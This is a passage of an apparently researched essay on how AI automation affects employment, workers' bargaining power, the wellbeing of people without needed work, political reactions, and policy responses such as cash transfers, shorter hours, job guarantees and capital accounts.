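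The Danish study can distinguish people who use AI from people whose jobs are merely exposed to it, which the American payroll records cannot do. But if chatbots reduced demand equally for everyone in an occupation, comparing users with non-users would not reveal the drop. The data also end before AI agents were widely used. Humlum and Vestergaard did find changes in the work itself, including new tasks in overseeing AI. Such changes could come well before any effect on pay.

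Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, found that unemployment has not risen more among workers in the jobs most affected by AI, Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar*. He identified those jobs using Anthropic's measure of observed exposure, which is based on the tasks people actually use Claude to automate rather than those a model could in theory speed up. Overall US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed people.

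McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. The US Labor Department's database contains no occupation for which Claude handles every task, and complex work still needs people to direct it and catch mistakes. He does not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably over the following year. He concedes that hiring of young workers has weakened in jobs exposed to AI, and that the outlook could change if AI begins to automate innovation.

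Dario Amodei, who runs the same company, warned in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's day. In June 2026 he again warned of lasting job losses. The data so far fit McCrory's account better than the 2025 warning, though the five-year period in that warning has not ended.

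Observed exposure is better than a guess about what AI might do, but it covers only one company's products. Unemployment figures are also a poor way to detect employers who stop hiring. An insurer that stops recruiting trainees lays nobody off, and a graduate who has never had a job does not count towards any occupation, because American statistics classify unemployed people by their last job. This may partly explain why McCrory finds no rise in unemployment while Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a growing gap among the young.

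These studies can't show whether Restrepo or his critics are right. Both sides expect people to remain valuable as long as machines can't do some essential part of the work, and McCrory's evidence suggests that every occupation still has such a part. Unemployment could therefore have been just as low in 2026 whether the economy was heading toward Restrepo's outcome or toward one where people remain essential permanently.

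### Being employed and being needed

A worker has power over her employer if her refusal to work would harm it. When the handler with nine automated tasks goes on strike, the insurer loses £300 an hour. Once a machine can do the tenth task, that loss falls to £10. She may keep her job and salary, but her manager can ignore her refusal.

Someone can be employed without being needed, and the reverse can also happen:

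| | Needed | Not needed |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | A handler who does the one task the agents cannot | An overseer whom the insurer keeps to reassure customers |
| Not employed | A retired handler who is the only person able to explain an old policy | A former handler whose work the agents now do |

Employment figures count the two people in the first row of the table the same way. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that such figures are not enough, because work gives people bargaining power as well as income. A worker who is needed can ask for more money, join a strike that harms the employer, or stop an order from being carried out by refusing it. The overseer in the top right can also refuse, but the agents will carry on without her.

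A law can make people necessary by requiring a human signature. If every doctor at Cigna had refused to sign denials, the company would have had to stop issuing them or break the law. But signing 50 denials in ten seconds requires only a medical licence, so Cigna could probably have replaced any one doctor who refused. A legal requirement therefore gives power mainly to overseers who can act together, for instance through a union or professional body, and little to one acting alone.

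Workers can also lose power before a machine replaces them. Leduc and Liu (2019), in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations*, built a model in which employers can fill a vacancy with either a person or a machine. In the model, the threat of automation weakens workers' position in wage negotiations even when companies don't carry it out. For example, an insurer that has tested agents on the tenth task can mention the results when the handler asks for a raise. The model doesn't measure how much pay workers have actually lost this way.

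Workers who use their bargaining power to raise pay can also make automation more attractive to employers. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2023) studied jobs that pay more than workers of the same ability could earn elsewhere, a premium economists call a rent. They argue that companies automate these jobs first because that saves the most money, and they find evidence for this in American data from 1980 to 2016. Workers who win higher pay may therefore also need to win protection against replacement, as dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts did.

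Today a general strike would reduce output by far more than labour's share of income, because most machines still need people to run, supply and repair them. Restrepo's equation implies that people could lose much of this power without losing pay. In the last row of the table of labour shares, people earn as much as in the first row, but a general strike would reduce output by only 1%. The loss of influence predicted under gradual disempowerment could therefore happen even if nearly everyone still had a job.

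The most direct test of whether an institution needs its workers is what happens when they stop working. The claims office might run just as well for a day without its five overseers. They might still be essential on the one day a year when the agents fail, but that would give them power only if the insurer believed it.

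## What happens to people whose work is no longer needed

The claims office once employed several dozen handlers, and most of them left when the agents took over. They lost their pay and the leverage of being able to strike. If the insurer had kept paying their full salaries, some people think the handlers would still have lost something important, while others think they would have been lucky.

### Two views of life without a job

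The social psychologist Marie Jahoda held that a job provides five things besides money: a time structure for the day, week and year; contact with people outside the family; a purpose shared with others; status and identity; and required activity (Bähr et al., 2022). The requirement matters because a handler who didn't feel like getting up still had to be at her desk by nine, where she talked to colleagues and did something customers wanted. Without the job, she could find all this elsewhere, but she would have to arrange it herself.

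The idea grew out of a study of Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile mill closed in 1929. *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, describes the village more than two years later, when only one family in five had anyone in regular work. Workers had long fought for more free time, but it proved "a tragic gift". One man accounted for an hour of his morning with the words "In the meantime midday comes around." Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging. Researchers watching the main street from a window saw 46 of 68 men stop at least twice as they walked down it, compared with 5 of 32 women.

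The women still had households to run, so their days kept their structure. Nearly all of them wanted to go back to the mill, even though working there had meant doing the housework late at night after a shift. Many said they wanted the money but also missed the company of other people and felt shut in at home.

The opposing view is that freedom from necessary work would be a gain if people's income and status were secure. In *Economic Possibilities for Our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that rich countries would become four to eight times richer within a century. He thought people might then work 15 hours a week, mostly because they would still want something to do. He expected the change to be difficult because people had learned for generations to strive rather than to enjoy themselves. But he thought they could learn to live well and would come to see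 the love of money as slightly shameful.

The philosopher John Danaher goes further in *Automation and Utopia* (2019). He argues that we should welcome the automation of paid work, which he thinks is bad for most people because it puts them under an employer's power and takes over the rest of their lives. He worries more about machines taking over science and other pursuits outside work, since people might then feel that nothing they do makes a difference. He favours a life built around games, crafts and communities, in which people choose their own goals. Chess is a modest example, because people still study it for years even though a phone can beat them.

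The villagers of Marienthal were poor as well as out of work, living on about a quarter of normal wages. The families that coped best had an average of 34 schillings a month per adult (counting each child as a fraction of an adult), while the families in despair or apathy had between 19 and 25. Some of the most energetic people had also left before the researchers arrived. Because the villagers lost their work and most of their income together, the study cannot show how much of the damage came from each.

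### When people lose work and income together

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) studied job loss and deaths among men in Pennsylvania who had worked for the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. It compared men who left shrinking firms between 1980 and 1986 with similar men who did not lose their jobs this way, counting a firm as shrinking if its workforce had fallen at least 30% below its peak. Because a mass layoff has little to do with any one worker's health, the comparison is fairly close to an experiment.

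In the year after losing their jobs, the men's death rate was 50–100% higher than expected. Twenty years later, it was still 10–15% higher. A man who lost his job at 40 would live 1.0 to 1.5 years less if the increase lasted for the rest of his life. There was little effect on men who lost their jobs close to retirement age.

Most of these men worked again. Sullivan and von Wachter found that losing their jobs had no significant long-run effect on employment, but the men's earnings stayed 15–20% lower. They calculate from the usual link between earnings and mortality that lower earnings could explain 50–75% of the long-run increase in deaths, and less stable earnings another 20–25%. Loss of purpose or routine would then explain little of the increase, though the calculation assumes that low earnings cause early deaths and do not just accompany them. The sharp rise in deaths in the first year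 may be due more to acute stress.

The setting also matters. Pennsylvania had a severe recession in the early 1980s, and many Americans lose their health insurance when they lose a job. Sullivan and von Wachter cite European studies with mixed results. Swedish men whose workplaces closed had a higher death rate for up to four years, while a Finnish study found no such effect.

When an area loses its main employers, the damage can spread beyond the people who worked for them. In *When Work Disappears* (2019), the economists Autor, Dorn and Hanson studied about 700 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2014, comparing places whose factories faced more competition from Chinese imports with places that faced less. To separate the effects of this competition from those of local problems, they used the growth of Chinese exports to other rich countries. In the harder-hit places,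 young men's employment and earnings fell relative to young women's, marriage and births declined, more men died early, and a larger share of children grew up in poor single-parent households.

Lost income contributed, since government payments replaced only a small part of it. But marriage fell after job losses in industries that mostly employed men, and losses in industries that mostly employed women did not have the same effect. So the harm seems to have depended partly on how well young men were doing compared with the women around them. In later work, the same economists found that employment in these places was still depressed in 2019, about a decade after the surge in imports levelled off.

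### When people keep the income

Researchers can separate the effects of work from those of pay by giving the same money to people with and without a job. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (2022) with 745 Rohingya refugees in camps in Bangladesh, where refugees may not legally work. One group got a part-time job for two months. On about three days a week, they walked around their part of the camp four times and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took roughly two and a half hours a day. A second group received the same pay just for answering a weekly survey, and a third answered the survey for a small fee.

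Compared with the third group, the workers' score on an index of wellbeing, which combined measures such as depression, stress and self-worth, rose by 0.21. The group that received only cash gained 0.06, which could be due to chance. After eight weeks, 69% of the workers were willing to work another week for nothing, and 77% of those would still do so if it meant giving up an easier activity that paid about $2.50, an amount equal to their average savings at the start. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the benefits were particularly clear among men.

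This is the best evidence for Jahoda's view, but it supports only part of her list. The workers felt more valuable to their families. Hussam and colleagues found little sign that the benefit came from the job's social side or its usefulness to the community, and the job did not change how people spent the rest of their day. The refugees also had very poor alternatives to work, and spent an average of eight waking hours a day napping, sitting idle or in similar "leisure". A handler with a full salary, a car and a choir has more to do with her free time. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying the size of the effect to other settings.

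People may need much less paid work than a full-time job provides. In *A shorter working week for everyone*, Kamerāde, Wang and colleagues used a British survey that questioned nearly 85,000 people of working age between 2009 and 2018, most of them more than once. They compared each person's mental health across periods when they worked different hours, and adjusted for changes in health and household income.

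| Change | Gain for men, on a 36-point scale | Gain for women |
|---|---|---|
| From unemployment to 1–8 hours a week | 1.11 | 0.93 |
| From unemployment to 37–40 hours a week | 1.78 | 1.16 |

One day's work gave men about 60% of the gain from full-time work and women about 80%, though the estimates for short hours are imprecise. Among people who already had jobs, no number of hours up to 48 was clearly best. But men who had been outside the labour market, for example through illness, improved clearly only when they worked more than 32 hours, and women's life satisfaction rose clearly only at 21–24 hours.

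The result gives Jahoda some support, because a little paid work helps even after adjusting for household income. It also fits Keynes's guess that 15 hours a week would be enough, and someone who works eight hours still has most of the week free. In *Shorter Working Week and Workers' Well-Being and Mental Health*, a related working paper, people often said they worked short hours because they wanted more freedom and autonomy. But people who choose to work one day a week may differ from those whose employer offers them nothing more.

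### Being out of work while others have jobs

Part of an unemployed person's unhappiness in Britain may come from comparing herself with other adults her age, most of whom have jobs. That part could shrink if hardly anyone needed to work.

*The need for work*, a study of 998 people in Germany, found that employees reported more time structure, social contact, shared purpose and activity than unemployed people, students, homemakers or pensioners did. But employees did not have significantly higher status than people outside the labour market. Retirement seems to take away some of the daily benefits of a job without the disgrace of unemployment.

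In *Changing Identity* (2014), Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb found that unemployed Germans become markedly more satisfied with their lives when they reach retirement, even though their days change little because they had no job to leave. The most likely reason is that nobody expects a pensioner to work. In *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003), the economist Andrew Clark found that unemployment hurt British men less when more people around them were also unemployed.

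The main results therefore apply to a society of optional work to different degrees:

| Evidence | Did people lose income? | Did most others have work? | What may carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoffs in Pennsylvania | Yes | Yes | The harm from lower and less stable earnings, if nobody replaces them |
| Marienthal | Yes, about three-quarters of it | Not in the village | The loss of routine, though poverty made it worse |
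| American factory areas | Yes | Yes, though fewer locally | The harm to places and families that fall behind others |
| Refugee camp | No | No | The value of a job where people have little else to do |
| British working hours | Adjusted for | Yes | The benefit of a little work, minus whatever came from escaping the stigma |

The refugee camp is the hardest case for the post-work view. Only 11% of the refugees had worked in the previous month, so those given cash had little reason to feel left behind, yet a job helped far more than money. But a job may have brought unusual prestige because so few people had one. None of these studies followed people who had a secure income for life, good ways to spend their time and neighbours in the same position.

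### A job that no longer matters

Some handlers may keep their jobs after their work stops making a difference. Suppose the insurer keeps an overseer to reassure customers, but its managers ignore her overrides. She still has a salary, regular hours, colleagues and a job title, so she has most of what Jahoda lists. But she may come to think her work serves no purpose.

The anthropologist David Graeber claimed that such jobs were already common. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) he defined them as jobs so pointless that even the people who do them cannot justify them, although they feel obliged to pretend otherwise. One of his five types, the "box ticker", is close to nominal oversight because it allows an organisation to claim to be doing something it is not. Graeber relied on accounts that people sent him and on a 2015 YouGov poll, in which 37% of British workers said their job made no meaningful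 contribution to the world. He believed that such jobs were growing in number and did serious psychological harm.

Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2022) tested Graeber's claims in *Alienation Is Not 'Bullshit'* using large surveys of European workers. The share who said they rarely or never felt their work was useful fell from 7.8% in 2005 to 4.8% in 2015. Cleaners and refuse workers, whose work Graeber considered useful, felt useless more often than many of the professionals he mocked. But he was right about the harm, since people who felt useless had worse mental wellbeing.

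Part of the gap between 37% and 4.8% exists because the surveys asked different questions. A payroll clerk may feel useful to her colleagues without thinking that she contributes to the world. The sociologist Simon Walo found in *'Bullshit' After All?* (2023) that 19% of American workers considered their jobs socially useless. People in finance and sales were more likely to say so even after he adjusted for working conditions, which partly supports Graeber.

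Soffia and colleagues argue that how employers treat people better explains why workers feel useless. Workers felt useless more often when managers showed them little respect or gave them few chances to use their own ideas. An overseer with 18 seconds per decision and a scorecard could feel useless even if she catches serious mistakes. A considerate manager could also make her feel valued when nothing she does affects the agents, and a survey about feelings would not reveal the problem.

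There is still little direct evidence about people who mainly approve machine output. One extreme example is the Israeli officer who described himself as a stamp of approval. In Anthropic's 2025 interviews with its own engineers, one said that feeling competent at programming was a core part of his job satisfaction, and another found a day of prompting Claude less fulfilling than writing code. Others discovered that they had cared mostly about what the code achieved.

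*Human-Generative AI Collaboration Enhances Task Performance but Undermines Human's Intrinsic Motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with more than 3,500 people. Participants did a writing or brainstorming task with or without an AI model, then a different task alone. The AI improved their work on the first task, but people who had used it were less motivated and more bored during the second. The tasks were short and participants directed the AI themselves, so the results are weak evidence of what years of approving claims would do to someone.

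### Politics where work disappeared

People who lose their work can still vote, so their political reactions affect everyone. In Marienthal they mostly withdrew from politics. Membership of the Social Democratic Party fell by 33% between 1927 and 1931, and subscriptions to its serious newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, despite a reduced rate for unemployed readers. Membership of a cremation society that spared families the cost of a funeral grew by 19%. Turnout stayed above 90%, but voting was compulsory, and the parties' shares of the vote barely changed. The authorities also received more anonymous reports accusing neighbours of working while claiming relief. There were 28 in 1930–31, up from nine in the previous two years, and 21 of the 28 were unfounded.

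Jahoda and colleagues noticed that this calm contrasted with the growing political violence in Germany. Mitchell draws on the same period to argue that the main danger comes from people in the middle who lose status and purpose, more than from those who fall into poverty. His paper offers no data of its own on this, but King, Rosen and colleagues (2008) support part of his argument in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*. They found that unemployed Germans tended to turn to the Communists, while the Nazis gained most among people who suffered economically but ran little risk of unemployment, such as shopkeepers and other self-employed people.

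More recent studies find a shift towards the political extremes. In *Importing Political Polarization?* (2020), Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Majlesi examined the American areas most exposed to Chinese imports. Majority-white areas became more likely to elect conservative Republicans to Congress, while majority-minority areas became more likely to elect liberal Democrats, and moderates lost in both. The economists call their evidence strong but not definitive.

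Losing work to machines may have similar effects. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021) studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015, and found that people whose jobs were more vulnerable to industrial robots supported the radical right more. These people also showed signs of feeling less able to influence politics. If AI spreads the losses to workers such as programmers and lawyers, the reaction could differ, because they have more money and better political connections than factory workers. It could also come sooner, since people react to the threat of losing a job as well as to the loss.

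### What each response restores

Governments could respond in several ways, and each gives back different things:

| Response | Income | Activity | Status | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash payments | Yes, while they last | Only what people arrange themselves | Perhaps, if everyone gets them | No more than they have as voters |
| Shorter hours for everyone | Only if hourly pay rises | Yes | Yes, people keep a job | Only if employers need the work |
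| Public employment | Yes | Yes | Yes, if others value the work | Only if the public needs the work |
| Shares in ownership | Yes, but it varies | No | Some, as an owner | Some, if the shares carry votes |

Recent trials suggest that cash does not make most people give up work. In the largest American trial, run by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) report that recipients worked one to two hours less a week and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their stress and mental health improved in the first year, but the improvement faded by the second. In a German trial that ended in 2024, 122 people received €1,200 a month for three years. They worked as much as the comparison group and were more satisfied with their lives.

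These results are weak evidence about a society without enough jobs, because most recipients had work or could look for it. All of them also knew the money would stop, so the trials cannot show what people would do with 30 years of payments. They do show that extra income can help without making people less willing to work, which answers one common objection.

Kamerāde and colleagues think it would be better to share out the work than to pay people who have none. The claims office needs 200 overseer hours a week. Instead of employing five people for 40 hours each, the insurer could employ 25 for eight hours each, and they would be fresher when they worked. But each would earn only a fifth of a full-time salary unless someone made up the difference, and working one day a week may not keep their skills sharp. If the overseers' decisions make no difference, sharing the work would only increase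 the number of pointless jobs from five to 25.

Fan, Schor and colleagues (2025) studied a milder change, a four-day week without a pay cut, among 2,896 employees of 141 organisations in six countries. After six months the employees were less burned out and more satisfied with their jobs, while staff at 12 organisations that had not made the change showed no such improvement. The organisations that made the change had volunteered, so they were probably the ones that could do so most easily, and a company that gains nothing from shorter hours has little reason to offer them.

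A government can also create jobs itself. In 2020 the Austrian employment service began offering a guaranteed job to long-term unemployed people in Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. *Employing the Unemployed of Marienthal* (Kasy and Lehner, 2022) describes the results. The researchers assigned about 60 participants at random to start earlier or later and compared the two groups. Those who had started had higher incomes and reported more time structure, social contact, shared purpose and recognition, much as Jahoda would have predicted. Their physical health did not change. The trial was small, and it compared a job with unemployment benefits, so unlike the refugee experiment, it does not separate the effects of work from those of pay.

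Public jobs can be pointless too if officials invent tasks to keep people busy. In its economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) suggests that if unemployment rises above its historical peaks, the United States should spend part of the gains from AI on work with people and communities. Teaching and healthcare already lack staff, so these jobs would be useful. If machines could not do them well, the workers would also have some leverage. The company accepts that seeing work as more than income is a value judgement, but says the staff shortages also support its case.

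Anthropic also warns that policy measures can conflict. Tax credits for companies that retain workers make sense during a temporary shock. But if most people's labour were no longer needed, the same credits could entrench the link between jobs and income when society might have to loosen it. This is partly the old disagreement between Jahoda and Keynes. A government that guarantees jobs keeps people's status tied to employment, which helps those who get jobs and makes life harder for those who do not.

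Anthropic wants to start now on a capital account for every American, which the government could partly fund with shares in AI companies. The company admits that such accounts grow too slowly to help people who lose their jobs soon. A $1,000 account growing 5% a year would hold about $2,650 after 20 years, less than a month's pay for most full-time American workers. Anthropic has an interest in proposals that let AI development continue, though it says it is willing to pay more tax and would support rules to slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10%. Its framework gives no trial results for shares in AI companies.

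Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found that the dividend did not reduce employment overall, though it increased part-time work. The payment is usually between $1,000 and $2,000, too little to live on. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend because the state had a budget shortfall. Residents had no way to make the fund pay the rest that year, though they could vote him out later.

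Owning shares directly gives people a firmer claim, and sometimes a say in what the company does. If the insurer's former handlers held 10% of its voting shares, they would receive a tenth of the dividends and could question the directors at the annual meeting. The other owners could still outvote them on how the agents treat customers and whether to hire anyone back.
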